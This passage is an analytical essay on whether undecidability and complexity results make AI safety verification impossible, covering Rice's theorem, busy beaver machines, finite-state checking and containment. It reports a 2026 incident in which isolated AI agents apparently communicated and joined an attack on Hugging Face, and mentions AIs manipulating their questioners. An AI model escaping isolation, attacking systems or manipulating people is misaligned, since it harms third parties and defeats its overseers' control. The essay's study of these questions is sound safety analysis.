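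The 63% depends heavily on the errors being independent. With the same one-in-a-billion chance of error per decision, the chance of at least one error in a billion decisions can be anywhere from one in a billion to certainty. It is one in a billion if all the errors would come from a single design flaw that has a one-in-a-billion chance of existing and would make every decision wrong, because the AI would then make either no errors or a billion of them. An error is certain if exactly one of the billion decisions must be wrong and each is equally likely to be the one.

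Copies of one AI are likely to share their flaws, which tends to lower the chance that any copy makes an error but makes the copies fail together. An opponent matters more than shared flaws. The pattern of memory access that causes a rowhammer fault might almost never occur in ordinary use, but an attacker can produce it as often as he likes. An error rate measured on typical inputs would then be of little use, and the same would be true if the AI itself were looking for such a weakness.

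The calculation also assumes that every error is a catastrophe. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy says that people have managed to make every large language model do something its developers didn't intend. Fridman replies that doing something unintended is different from doing something destructive, and very different from hurting billions of people. If only one error in a million were catastrophic, the 63% would fall to about one in a million. Yampolskiy can answer that the proportion of catastrophic errors will rise as people give AIs more power, but then he has to estimate that proportion, and he can't do so by counting jailbreaks.

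People may also catch errors before they do harm. If a reviewer independently stopped 99% of the errors in the original example, the chance that at least one got through would be about 1%. A reviewer who shared the AI's blind spots, or whom the AI could deceive, would stop far fewer. Some errors also can't be undone, even if someone notices them immediately.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is some evidence about how far practical confidence can be trusted. OpenAI's account, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although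 they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI had evidently been confident that its agents would stay where it put them, and it was wrong. That supports Alfonseca and colleagues' doubt that our confidence in phones should extend to more capable systems, particularly as the victim announced the attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible. But OpenAI did find out, moved to contain the agents and later paused some of its training for two weeks, so this failure left people another chance. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that the agents had been at work for four months and that nobody had noticed for months, which is a more alarming timeline than OpenAI's dates for the attack.

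None of these accounts depends on undecidability. Klein's team proved, among other things, that their kernel could keep programs apart, so one could as easily take the incident as a reason to verify more software.

### What the theorem adds

A defender who argues from the stakes is estimating a risk, and it is hard to see what Rice's theorem contributes to the estimate. If somebody discovered a general safety checker, contrary to the theorem, but nobody ran it on an AI that was about to go into service, the chance of that AI causing a catastrophe would not change. The theorem applies equally to drug pumps, and it doesn't make a pump that has been proved to stay within its maximum dose any more likely to exceed it.

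Yampolskiy moves from proof to estimate when he puts the chance of disaster at 99.99% or more. An interviewer for Info-Tech Research Group asked why he didn't say 100%, and he answered that he could be wrong and that one of his proofs might not be solid. He is right to admit this, but one in ten thousand is a very small allowance for mistakes in a long argument, especially from someone who believes all programs have bugs.

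The best rejoinder is that the theorem rules out a general safety checker, which developers could have run on every new AI without anyone having to argue about probabilities. Instead, somebody has to make a safety case for each system, or for each family of systems that a single proof covers, and make it again when the system changes. This could be very demanding for an AI that rewrote its own code. The rejoinder is correct, and it is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to have a safety test that works on every AI. But it leaves open how hard it would be to make the case for a particular AI, and whether it could be made at all.

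Yampolskiy tries to close this gap by counting researchers. He accepts that safety researchers could in theory avoid Rice's theorem by designing a particular AI to be safe, but he doubts that they will build the first general AI. A leading machine-learning conference draws more than 10,000 people, and a safety workshop there draws perhaps 100, or about 1%. Even if safety researchers were ten times as productive as the others, they would have only about a 9% chance of building the first general AI. He says that leaves a 91% chance of having to deal with "an arbitrary AI".

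The numbers are rough, since companies don't choose their designers at random from conference attendees. The larger problem is that Yampolskiy uses "arbitrary" to describe a program whose builders didn't think much about safety, while in Rice's theorem it means that the checker must handle every possible program. Hiring more safety researchers would make a program of Yampolskiy's kind less likely, but it wouldn't affect Rice's theorem. Such a program could be extremely dangerous, and nobody might ever prove anything useful about it, but it would still be one program, written by people who could have written a different one.

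## All programs, one program, and one program on every input

Others besides Yampolskiy also confuse claims about one program with claims about all programs. The mistake is easy to make because a proof that one program is safe has to cover every possible input, and there can be infinitely many, so a claim about everything that program might do starts to sound like a claim about all programs.

The claims are easier to tell apart in symbols. Let Safe(p, x) mean that program p does nothing forbidden when it runs on input x. Let c be a checker that always finishes and answers yes or no. The signs ∀, ∃, ¬ and ⇔ mean "for every", "there is", "not" and "exactly when".

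1. ¬∃c ∀p [c(p) = yes ⇔ ∀x Safe(p, x)]. No checker is right about every program.
2. For a given program p: ¬∃c ∀x [c(x) = yes ⇔ Safe(p, x)]. No checker is right about every input to p.
3. For a given program p: ¬∃π [π is a proof that ∀x Safe(p, x)]. Nobody can prove that p is safe on every input.

Claim 1 is Rice's theorem, as long as safety is a semantic property that some programs have and others lack.

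Claim 2 is true of some programs and false of many others. It is true of an interpreter (a program that runs any program it receives as text) that will do harm when told to, such as the obedient surgeon. It is false of a program that prints one harmless sentence. It is also false of a program that does harm whenever its input begins with the letter Q and otherwise does nothing. That program is unsafe, but anyone can tell which inputs will cause harm by reading the first letter.

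People usually mean claim 3 when they say that nobody can verify a particular AI. Claim 3 doesn't follow from claim 1, because Rice's theorem is true and yet we can easily prove the one-sentence program safe.

Claim 3 follows from claim 2, but this does little to support the impossibility position. If p is safe on every input, a checker that always answers yes is right about every input to p, so claim 2 is false of p. Claim 2 can therefore be true only of a program that is unsafe on some input, and nobody can prove that such a program is safe on every input.

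This weakens the version of the harm proof in which the superintelligence is a single universal machine and the undecidable question is which inputs make it do harm. That question is undecidable only if some inputs would make the machine do harm. With an obedient interpreter, one is easy to find, such as an instruction to do harm at once. Designers who discover this about their machine need a different machine, not a cleverer checker. The new machine could run whatever program it receives but deny it access to anything dangerous, as the seL4 kernel can. Claim 2 does show that they can't keep the obedient machine and screen its inputs perfectly, because any screen that always finishes will let some harmful inputs through or turn some harmless ones away.

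### Why a single question is always decidable

The safety of any one program is decidable, and Rice's theorem does not imply otherwise. Consider two checkers, one that always prints "yes" and one that always prints "no". One of them is right about that program, so an algorithm that gives the correct answer exists, though we may have no idea which of the two it is.

Only an infinite collection of questions can be undecidable. For a single question, or a million of them, a finite table could hold all the answers.

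Goldbach's conjecture, for example, states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it since 1742. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Turing machine with only 25 states that tests the even numbers one by one and halts if it finds a counterexample. Whether this machine halts is decidable, because either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. This doesn't help mathematicians, who want a reason to believe one answer rather than the other.

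We may lack a proof about a single program, meaning a derivation of the answer from axioms we accept. But it is never literally true that the safety of a particular AI is undecidable. It is often true that nobody has proved the AI safe. It might also be true that nobody ever will, but that claim needs an argument about that AI.

### Source code and alignment oracles

The forum post *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much from studying AI source* concerns thought experiments in which one agent reads another's source code to find out how it makes decisions, perhaps to blackmail it. The poster correctly observes that no agent can do this reliably "against arbitrary B", where B is the other agent. The poster then suggests that the blackmail can't work, since the blackmailer can't determine how its victim makes decisions. This supposedly holds even if the two are clones, because an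 agent can't determine how it makes decisions from its own code either.

One commenter replied that the theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving things about specific programs, such as "return 0". Another pointed to languages such as Coq and Idris, whose checkers accept a program only if it is sure to halt. Programmers who use these languages routinely get machine-made proofs that their programs halt. The checkers can do this because they also reject some programs that would halt. A third commenter, who had helped write CSER's response to Alfonseca and colleagues, said that this type of reasoning "proves too much".

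Clones are the easiest case. An agent can compare the other's code with its own, letter by letter. If the code matches, both agents will do the same thing in the same situation, even if neither can predict what that will be. In other cases, what an agent can learn about the other depends on how the other's code is written. An agent that wanted others to trust it could use simple code and attach a proof, while one with something to hide could make its code as confusing as possible, and we can't use Rice's theorem to predict which kind we will meet.

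*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) makes a similar mistake after a valid proof. The essay describes a hypothetical "alignment oracle" that could tell whether a given language model, with a given input, would ever output a sentence advocating violence. It rules out this oracle by adapting the harm proof, replacing the program with a language model that simulates a Turing machine and advocates violence if the machine halts.

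The proof only rules out an oracle for all language models, not a language model that never advocates violence. It therefore doesn't support the essay's next claim, that it is "a mathematical fact that even apparently simple forms of alignment" are impossible. If a model picks every reply from a list of a thousand harmless sentences, anyone can prove that it will never advocate violence by reading the list. That model would not be a useful chatbot, and the proof doesn't help to answer the serious question of whether anyone can prove the same of a good one.

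*The hard problem of hard alignment* partly retreats from its conclusion. It grants that most alignment researchers don't aim for an AI that never misbehaves under any circumstances, and calls this goal a "straw man". A note added later links to research on adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to make a trained model misbehave. That research is much better evidence for pessimism than the proof, because it concerns language models that people use.

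A Russian-language news article from autumn 2026, РБК-Украина's *8 квадриллионов лет на проверку* ("8 quadrillion years to check"), makes the same mistake. It correctly describes Rice's theorem as a limit on checking arbitrary code, but then reports that the theorem makes it mathematically impossible to guarantee an AI's safe behaviour in every situation. It also warns that checking six safety parameters with ten settings each would mean analysing a million combinations. A million is not many for a computer, and the proof about the drug pump covered infinitely many sequences of requests without trying any of them.

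### One program in an open-ended world

A defender of the impossibility proofs can grant that only one program needs checking and still argue that this just moves the problem from the program to its environment. "Return 0" does the same thing wherever it runs, but an AI acts in a world full of people, other programs and events that its designers never imagined. Calling it safe is a claim about one program in every state of the world that could matter, including states that contain an adversary trying to make the AI go wrong. The designers can weaken the guarantee or describe the world more narrowly, but then they have to ask whether their description still fits the real world.

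This is the best counter to the forum corrections, and it is right about where the difficulty lies. But undecidability may not move to the environment along with the difficulty. The pump's proof covered environments that contained unpredictable programs, because it was about the pump's own actions. The same kind of proof is possible for an AI when the specification restricts the AI's own actions.

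The problem arises when the specification is about consequences. Suppose somebody has wired the pump's power light to a bomb. Switching on the pump now kills people, even if it never delivers any of the drug. If "every possible environment" includes this one, neither the pump nor anything else that affects the world is safe in all of them. As with the obedient interpreter, nobody can prove the safety claim because it is false.

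Designers therefore have to choose which environments their guarantee will cover, and they need good reasons to think the others won't occur. Those reasons will be about wiring, human behaviour and adversaries' likely plans. The programme of Dalrymple and colleagues uses a world model for this task, which becomes harder as an AI gets more ways to affect the world.

### A harmless program without a proof

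Something close to claim 3 is true of some individual safe programs. The earlier argument about pump controllers showed that some safe programs must lack a proof of safety, but it didn't identify one. Gödel's second theorem lets us write down such a program.

Let F be a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can list one after another. Suppose F is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Now consider this program, which takes no input:

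```
for each proof in F, shortest first:
    if it is a proof that 0 = 1:
        HarmHumans()
```

The program searches for a contradiction in F and harms people if it finds one. We can show in three steps that F cannot prove it harmless:

1. If F is consistent, it contains no proof that 0 = 1. The program therefore searches forever and never harms anyone.
2. Suppose F contained a proof that the program is harmless. The program does harm exactly when F contains a proof that 0 = 1, and this is simple enough to prove within F. So F would also contain a proof of its own consistency.
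3. By Gödel's second theorem, that can happen only if F is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof that the program is harmless.

We can choose F to be ZFC, the axioms of set theory from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics. In 2016, Aaronson announced in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that his student Adam Yedidia had built an explicit Turing machine with 7,918 states whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. The smallest such machine now known has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Vladimir Reshetnikov found it on 21 October 2026, and the AI model Claude helped write a computer-checkable proof. The record had been 432 states at the start of that month and had fallen to 230 two days before his discovery.

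Reshetnikov's machine lists proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Leaving out the axiom makes no difference, because ZF and ZFC prove that exactly the same machines run forever. The result assumes that ZF is sound as well as consistent, because a consistent system could still prove falsely that the machine halts. Each state has one instruction for reading a 0 and one for reading a 1, so the machine has at most 430 instructions. A program can therefore be far smaller than a modern AI and still be impossible to prove safe in ZFC.

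However, this gives us little reason to fear such a program. Anyone who relies on a proof in ZFC already relies on ZFC being consistent, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that a dangerous program is safe. They have just as much reason to believe that a search for a contradiction in ZFC will never find one. If they added "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, they could easily prove that the search is harmless, although they could not easily prove the same about a similar search for a contradiction in the new system.

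So the order of the quantifiers matters here too. For every suitable system F there is a safe program that F cannot prove safe, but every safe program can be proved safe in some true system, because we can take "this program is safe" as an axiom. Such a proof is as unhelpful as the checker that always prints "yes", since it gives nobody a reason to believe the axiom.

To use Gödel's theorem against a particular AI, someone would have to show that the AI's safety depends on something like the consistency of ZFC. Yedidia and Reshetnikov built machines with this kind of dependence, but they had to design it in deliberately. If an AI's designers discovered such a dependence by accident, they could probably remove it, since few products need to search for contradictions in set theory.

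### The busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues use a different example, the busy beaver game, to show how hard it can be to settle what a particular program will do. The mathematician Tibor Radó proposed the game in 1962. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any Turing machine with n states and two symbols takes before halting, when started on a blank tape. If an algorithm could compute S(n) for every n, we could run any such machine for more than S(n) steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt. That would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

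Each S(n) is still a single number, and a short program can print any one number. In the forum thread *The Smallest Non-Computable Busy Beaver Number*, one poster missed this and claimed that the 7,918th busy beaver number "is not computable". Another explained that Aaronson and Yedidia had only shown that nobody can prove its value from ZFC, and that stronger axioms could in principle settle it.

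Alfonseca and colleagues understand this point. They explain that the busy beaver problem can be decided for a given number of states, but that the algorithm has to grow more complex without limit as that number increases. They then ask the reader to imagine preventing a program from behaving as a busy beaver, instead of containing a superintelligence. When they wrote, mathematicians had the exact answer only for machines with fewer than five states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. Alfonseca and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that determining whether a superintelligent machine could harm people would be harder, because the machine would be so much larger.

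All the five-state cases have since been settled. In spring 2024 mxdys, a pseudonymous contributor to the online collaboration bbchallenge, released a proof that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof assistant Coq checked every step. Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case in 1983, predicted in 1990 that this value would "never be proved".

Blanchard and colleagues explain that the proof starts with almost 17 trillion five-state machines. Many are the same apart from the names of their states or differ only in instructions that they never use, and removing these duplicates left 181,385,789 machines. The collaboration then wrote a series of algorithms that could each handle a large family of machines. Most worked by finding a set of configurations that includes the machine's starting point, that the machine cannot leave, and in which it never halts. This is the same idea as the invariant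 in the pump's proof.

Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them enters a loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and the Coq proof for another is almost 7,000 lines long. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev listed 43 machines as unsolved, which is the source of the figure of about 40. All 13 machines were either on that list or among those he claimed to have solved by hand.

Leroy and Klein wrote CompCert and seL4 so that they could prove things about them, which left open whether the same was possible for software not written for that purpose. This result shows that it sometimes is. The five-state machines are every program of a certain size, so nobody designed them, and people settled whether each one halts even though the halting problem is undecidable. However, these programs are tiny and have no input or contact with the world, and settling them took about four decades from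 the first organised search in 1983.

Six-state machines are much harder. When Blanchard and colleagues wrote their paper, about 1,214 of roughly 33 billion remained unsolved. One of these, called Antihydra, amounts to a question about a sequence of numbers. The sequence starts at 8, and each number is one and a half times the previous one, rounded down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine halts if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. By a rough estimate, the chance of this is less than one in 10^224,000,000, but nobody has proved that it won't happen. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they acknowledge that they are following a tradition of such predictions.

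BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports a clear rise in the number of six-state machines solved in September 2026, largely because people used AI solvers more. In October, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), a news report in Russian, described a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge had built with the AI model Gemini. The system found rules that describe the behaviour of 11 six-state machines and proved them in Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. The rules compress many steps of a machine's run into one, but we still don't know whether any of the 11 machines halts. A proven description of how a program works may therefore not be enough to tell whether it will ever do the thing we care about.

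Even ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, cannot settle S(n) for every n. BusyBeaverWiki puts the smallest n for which it fails between 6 and 215, and Aaronson, in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, suggested that it might be as low as 7, 8 or 9. If he is right, ZFC cannot settle whether certain very short programs halt.

But some longer programs are still within their reach. Finding S(n) requires settling every n-state machine, including the hardest one. A million-state machine that only moves right is much easier to understand than Antihydra, which has six states. An advanced AI may be extremely hard to understand, partly because of its size, but the busy beaver doesn't show how hard, because the AI's designers don't have to settle every other program of that size.

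## Whether finite computers escape the proofs

Turing gave his machines an endless tape, and the proof that the halting problem is undecidable depends on it. No computer that anyone could build has endless memory. One might therefore object that the theorems apply only to imaginary machines, and that a general safety checker for real ones exists. Melo and colleagues anticipate this objection, which is correct but limited.

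### Why a finite machine must halt or repeat

Suppose a computer has n bits of memory, counting everything it stores, including its program and its current place in the program. Each bit is 0 or 1, so the computer has at most 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose also that it receives nothing from outside. Its current state then determines the next one, so if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same loop forever. Since it has at most 2ⁿ states, it must either halt or return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps.

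Take a machine with three bits, whose state we can read as a number from 0 to 7. At each step the machine squares its number, adds 1 and keeps only the last three bits of the result, which is the remainder after dividing by 8. It starts at 000, and we call it unsafe if it ever reaches 111, the number 7. Its run begins like this:

000 → 001 → 010 → 101 → 010

In decimal, 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, 2 to 5, and 5 to 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. The machine has been in that state before, so it will alternate between 010 and 101 forever and never reach 111. We only had to follow it for four steps, and eight would be enough for any three-bit machine.

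The same method works for every closed machine with a fixed memory of n bits. A checker can run a copy of the machine for 2ⁿ steps, and if the machine hasn't done something by then, it never will. This result is stronger than the trivial decidability of any single question, because one algorithm gives the right answer for infinitely many machines. The algorithm is a general safety checker for these machines, and Rice's theorem does not apply to them.

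Input from outside makes the search longer, but the search still finishes. If a user can press one of two buttons at each step, each state has two possible successors. The checker can mark every state that some sequence of presses leads to, and it will eventually run out of new ones because there are only 2ⁿ. But n has to include everything the machine can write to and later read, such as a rented server or a notebook that a human keeps for it.

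### The cost of trying every state

Melo and colleagues use one megabit of memory as an example. That is 125 kilobytes, less than most phone photos take up, but it allows 2^1,000,000 states, a number with 301,030 digits. A supercomputer taking a billion billion steps every second since the Big Bang would have taken fewer than 10³⁶. Marvin Minsky, who set out the finite-state argument in a 1967 textbook, warned that we should be suspicious of arguments based on mere finiteness when the numbers are this large.

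Melo and colleagues add that checking a computer takes a much larger computer, and checking that one takes a larger one still, so there will always be a computer that nobody has checked. This is partly wrong. Checking a closed machine with n bits takes only roughly twice the memory, with n bits for a copy of the machine and about n more to count its steps, so the real constraint is time. The regress is also avoidable, because the checker is a short program that copies, counts and compares, and we can prove it correct on paper without going through all its states.

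They advise building AIs that are sure to halt within a tractable number of steps, and suggest 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. The supercomputer above could run 2^80 steps in two weeks. They would also like the AI to have only about 32 final states, so that human specialists could examine each one.

But there can still be too many runs to check, even if each run has a limited length. An AI that reads 1,000 bits, about a sentence of text, has 2^1,000 possible inputs, and nobody could try them all even if each run took a single step. Melo and colleagues accept this for neural networks, whose alignment they call "decidable, though intractable".

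But trying every case is a crude way to check a machine, and sometimes there is a much better one. Suppose we enlarge the toy machine to a million bits. It still squares its number and adds 1, but it now keeps the last million bits of the result, and we call it unsafe if all of them are ever 1. Nobody could run it for 2^1,000,000 steps. But the last three bits of a square depend only on the last three bits of the number squared, so the large machine's last three bits go through the same sequence as the toy's. They are never 111, so the million bits are never all 1.

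Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives good reasons to think that no fast method can settle such questions for every machine. "Fast" here usually means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³, whereas trying every case takes 2ⁿ steps.

### Circuits that never output "unsafe"

A circuit without memory is one of the simplest finite devices. It has n input wires, some gates that compute AND, OR and NOT, and an output wire that signals either "safe" or "unsafe". It always finishes. We want to know whether it signals "safe" on all 2ⁿ inputs.

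If a circuit behaves badly on some input, anybody can confirm this by running the circuit once on that input. If it behaves well on every input, there may be no evidence that is equally quick to check. Problems in which every "no" answer has a short, quickly checked proof form a class called coNP. Deciding whether a circuit behaves well on every input is coNP-complete, which means that the problem is in coNP and that a computer can quickly translate every other coNP problem into it.

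The difficulty comes from a hard logic problem called satisfiability. The problem is to find out whether any choice of yes-or-no values for a formula's variables makes the formula true, where the formula looks like "(a or b) and (not a or c)" but has thousands of variables. We can easily build a circuit that reads the values, evaluates the formula and outputs "unsafe" if the formula is true. The circuit is safe exactly when no choice of values makes the formula true, so a fast checker for all circuits would also solve satisfiability fast. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

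*Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* (2023) applies the same trick to much larger objects. A small circuit can describe an enormous network of points if it takes the labels of any two points and outputs whether a line joins them. Even deciding whether every point is joined to every other is then coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in coNP. A computer's states form such a network because its wiring is a circuit that determines which state follows which.

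Researchers have sought a finite version of Rice's theorem since the 1990s. According to *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Borchert and Stephan began the search by proposing to study properties of circuits instead of programs. *Circuit metaconstruction in logspace for Rice-like complexity lower bounds* (2025) concerns automata networks, in which many small components, each with a few possible states, change according to one another's states. In a broad class of questions about how these networks behave over time, every non-trivial one is NP-hard or coNP-hard.

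Unlike Rice's theorem, the finite version seems to have exceptions. *Hardness of monadic second-order formulae over succinct graphs* constructs a non-trivial question that can be hard in this sense only if satisfiability has a fast algorithm for a wide range of problem sizes, which few people expect.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) treats an AI as a policy, a function from inputs to outputs, and assumes an architecture flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on a large set of inputs. Yao counts a policy as safe only if it causes no catastrophe on any input. Yao finds that verifying this is coNP-complete, and concludes from this and several other arguments that a "safety-critical AI system" is a logical impossibility.

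The coNP result doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It concerns the hardest policies the architecture can express, but the same architecture can express a policy that gives one harmless answer to everything. Yao also acknowledges that for decades engineers have successfully used model checking, an automatic search through a system's states, on hardware and software, although the number of states has always limited it.

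Yao claims that verification is still coNP-complete if we tolerate a small rate of error. If that rate is the share of randomly drawn inputs on which the policy is unsafe, an exact answer could still be hard to find, but enough random tests without a failure would be good evidence that the share is small.

### Checkers with a deadline

The claim that circuits are hard to check depends on an unproved assumption, but the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, does not need one. It states, roughly, that with enough extra time a computer can solve problems that no computer can solve without it. The proof adapts the halting argument to checkers that must answer by a deadline.

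Suppose a checker always answers within a million steps. We can write a program q that runs the checker on q's own text, calls HarmHumans() if the answer is "safe", and stops without doing anything if the answer is "unsafe". The checker is wrong about q, even though q always finishes soon after the checker answers. Whether q does harm is decidable, since we could simulate its run, but that would take more than a million steps.

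The same construction works when the deadline grows with the length of the program. Suppose we want to know whether a program n characters long does harm within 2ⁿ steps. We can always find out by simulating 2ⁿ steps. But no checker can answer correctly for every program in n² steps, or n¹⁰⁰, or any other fixed power of n.

Program q defeats the checker only because it has room to store the checker and time to run it. Melo and colleagues notice this about their own adversarial model, which contains the verifier's code and so needs a computer at least as large as the verifier's. An AI on a small device might not have room to store its checker. One that ran for years after a week of checking could have plenty of time to run the checker, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a particular AI behaves like q.

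The finite-state reply is about limits on memory, but the theorem also concerns limits on time. Deciding whether a closed machine with n bits ever reaches an unsafe state is one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Nearly everyone expects that some of these problems have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it.

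Another of these problems is checking a finite system against rules about the order of events. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, mentions it as one reason to doubt that a general procedure could certify alignment in open-ended conditions, but adds that such results concern the worst case and do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

### Every finite structure at once

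In a June 2026 preprint responding to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita argues that undecidability returns even in a finite world. His argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950.

A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with some relations among them, such as the runners in a race and the relation "finished ahead of". The statement "if the runners finished in order without ties, then somebody came last" is true of any finite race but would be false of an endless line of runners. Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every statement of this kind, whether it is true in all finite structures.

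If a statement is false in some finite structure, we can find that out by checking all the structures with one object, then all those with two, and so on. If it is true in every finite structure, the search never ends, and no algorithm can calculate how far we must search before we can conclude that it is true.

The proof turns halting into a question about finite structures. Picture the complete record of a Turing machine's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. For any machine M, we can write a single statement that requires all of the following:

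1. The rows are in order and so are the columns, and each order has a first member.
2. In the first row, M is in its starting state and the tape contains its input.
3. Each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and squares that M does not write on stay the same.
4. In some row, M has halted.

If M halts after 500 steps, a grid with a little over 500 rows makes the statement true, but if M never halts, no finite grid does. The statement's negation is therefore true in all finite structures exactly when M runs forever, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given statement is true in all finite structures would solve the halting problem.

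Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible configuration of hardware. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a safety property holds "across all possible finite hardware configurations" and that this "forecloses the finite-world escape from Rice and Gödel".

Yet he concedes that an exhaustive search can settle the question for any one fixed structure, and the finite-state reply claimed no more than that. Someone about to switch on a computer with a megabit of memory wants to know about that computer, not computers of every size. Because it is finite, questions about it are not strictly undecidable, although its finiteness gives her no practical way to answer them.

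Gumbau Mezquita responds that an AI that modifies itself won't stay in one configuration, so a guarantee has to cover whatever it turns into. But on fixed hardware, the AI's program is part of its memory, so every version of itself that it could write is already among the 2ⁿ states, and a search through those states would cover them all. His argument requires an AI that can keep acquiring memory without limit. With any limit, even one bit for every atom in the Earth, the question becomes decidable again. Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when there is no largest size, so his argument again relies on the infinity that the finite-state reply removed.

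Designers might still want a guarantee for every size, since an AI could acquire more memory than it started with. Sometimes they can have one. Consider a program that sorts a list by inserting each item in turn into its proper place among those already sorted. The sorted part is in order when it contains one item, and every insertion keeps it in order, so the program correctly sorts lists of every length. The proof about the squaring machine also works for every size from three bits up. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single method for all statements, but we can still prove some particular statements for all sizes.

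Gumbau Mezquita argues separately that checking even a single finite environment can take too long. He concludes that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable for every specification, on the usual assumption that some problems in PSPACE have no fast solution. He overstates one step by taking this assumption to rule out every method quicker than exponential, since it is compatible with a method that takes 2^√n steps. But his conclusion doesn't need that step, and he notes that not every specification is intractable.

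He illustrates the difficulty with chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. In principle, we could work backwards from the final positions to find the best move in each of the others. At a billion billion positions a second, this would take more than 200 million times the age of the universe. The ordinary board is hard because it has so many positions and nobody has found a shortcut. The theorems about the hardness of chess concern boards of every size and don't apply to the ordinary board alone. Yet players have known for centuries how to force mate with a king and a rook against a lone king, without having to solve the rest of the game.

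## Whether a capable AI must run arbitrary code or rewrite itself

A compiler does one job, which its designers know in advance, but Alfonseca and colleagues expect that a superintelligence would have to cope with whatever the world presented. They therefore assume that it can simulate a universal machine, and conclude that methods for verifying restricted classes of programs can't help. If they are right, Leroy's success in verifying a compiler is little evidence that AI can be verified. Gumbau Mezquita adds another kind of generality, an AI's unlimited ability to rewrite itself.

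### Running whatever program arrives

CSER reply that designers could engineer an AI "to not execute arbitrary subroutines". They think an AI could surpass people at every task people routinely face without being able to run arbitrary programs, because those tasks are not arbitrary. They also doubt that a system that kept running arbitrary programs would deserve to be called superintelligent, since an intelligent system would choose programs likely to finish and to help with the problem at hand.

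As the surgeon's case showed, a system that can run any program need not run every program it is given. Recent theoretical work suggests that the ability itself is easy to obtain with transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that a fixed transformer with finite precision is not universal, but that an agent combining such transformers with a memory and some simple tools is. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates a similar result and spells out the construction. The agent stores a Turing machine's tape in an external memory, as blocks labelled with their addresses, and retrieves each block when it needs it. The memory has to grow with the input, so no physical agent is strictly universal.

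Systems can also be universal by accident. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, an online catalogue of such systems, claims that it is difficult to write a useful system that isn't universal. If so, CSER's engineers couldn't just leave a feature out and would have to work to keep the AI from becoming universal, although the catalogue allows that careful engineering can do this.

By 2026 AI companies sold agents that write and run programs as part of their ordinary work, because this is one of the most useful things an agent can do. Suppose a user asks such an agent to run a program T on an input I and to email a stranger if T finishes. If the agent complies and has no time limit, this is HaltHarm with an email in place of the harm. No algorithm can decide, for every such request, whether the agent will send the email. CSER are right that engineers could build AI without this ability, but that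 offers little reassurance when they have commercial reasons to include it.

### Access to the button

Now suppose the agent has no way to send email. It can run T indefinitely, and we know it will not send an email even if we don't know whether T halts.

A commenter on an online forum made this point about the 2016 preprint by imagining a world in which the only way to harm people is to press a red button. The proof shows that no general procedure can determine whether a computer that can press the button will press it. But somebody might still build a useful machine that can't reach the button, or one with a device that destroys the machine if it gets too close.

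The harm proof assumes that running T is harmless and that all the harm comes from the instruction that follows. Otherwise, HaltHarm might harm people even when T never halted, and the proof would fail. A universal machine without such an instruction would be safe, so universality defeats containment only if the machine can also act on what it computes.

An AI is not much use unless its output has some effect. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss this before their proof. Sealing the AI in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, would give up its benefits. An AI that only answers questions would be more useful, but they cite an experiment by Yudkowsky as showing that it might manipulate the people it talks to. Yampolskiy once suggested restricting its answers to "yes" and "no". Even then, somebody might ask whether a new drug is safe and believe a false answer.

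An AI in the real world therefore has many ways to do harm, and people will carry out some of them on its behalf. The forum commenter accepted that isolating a machine from all of them is probably impossible in practice, but noted that the proof does not depend on this worry.

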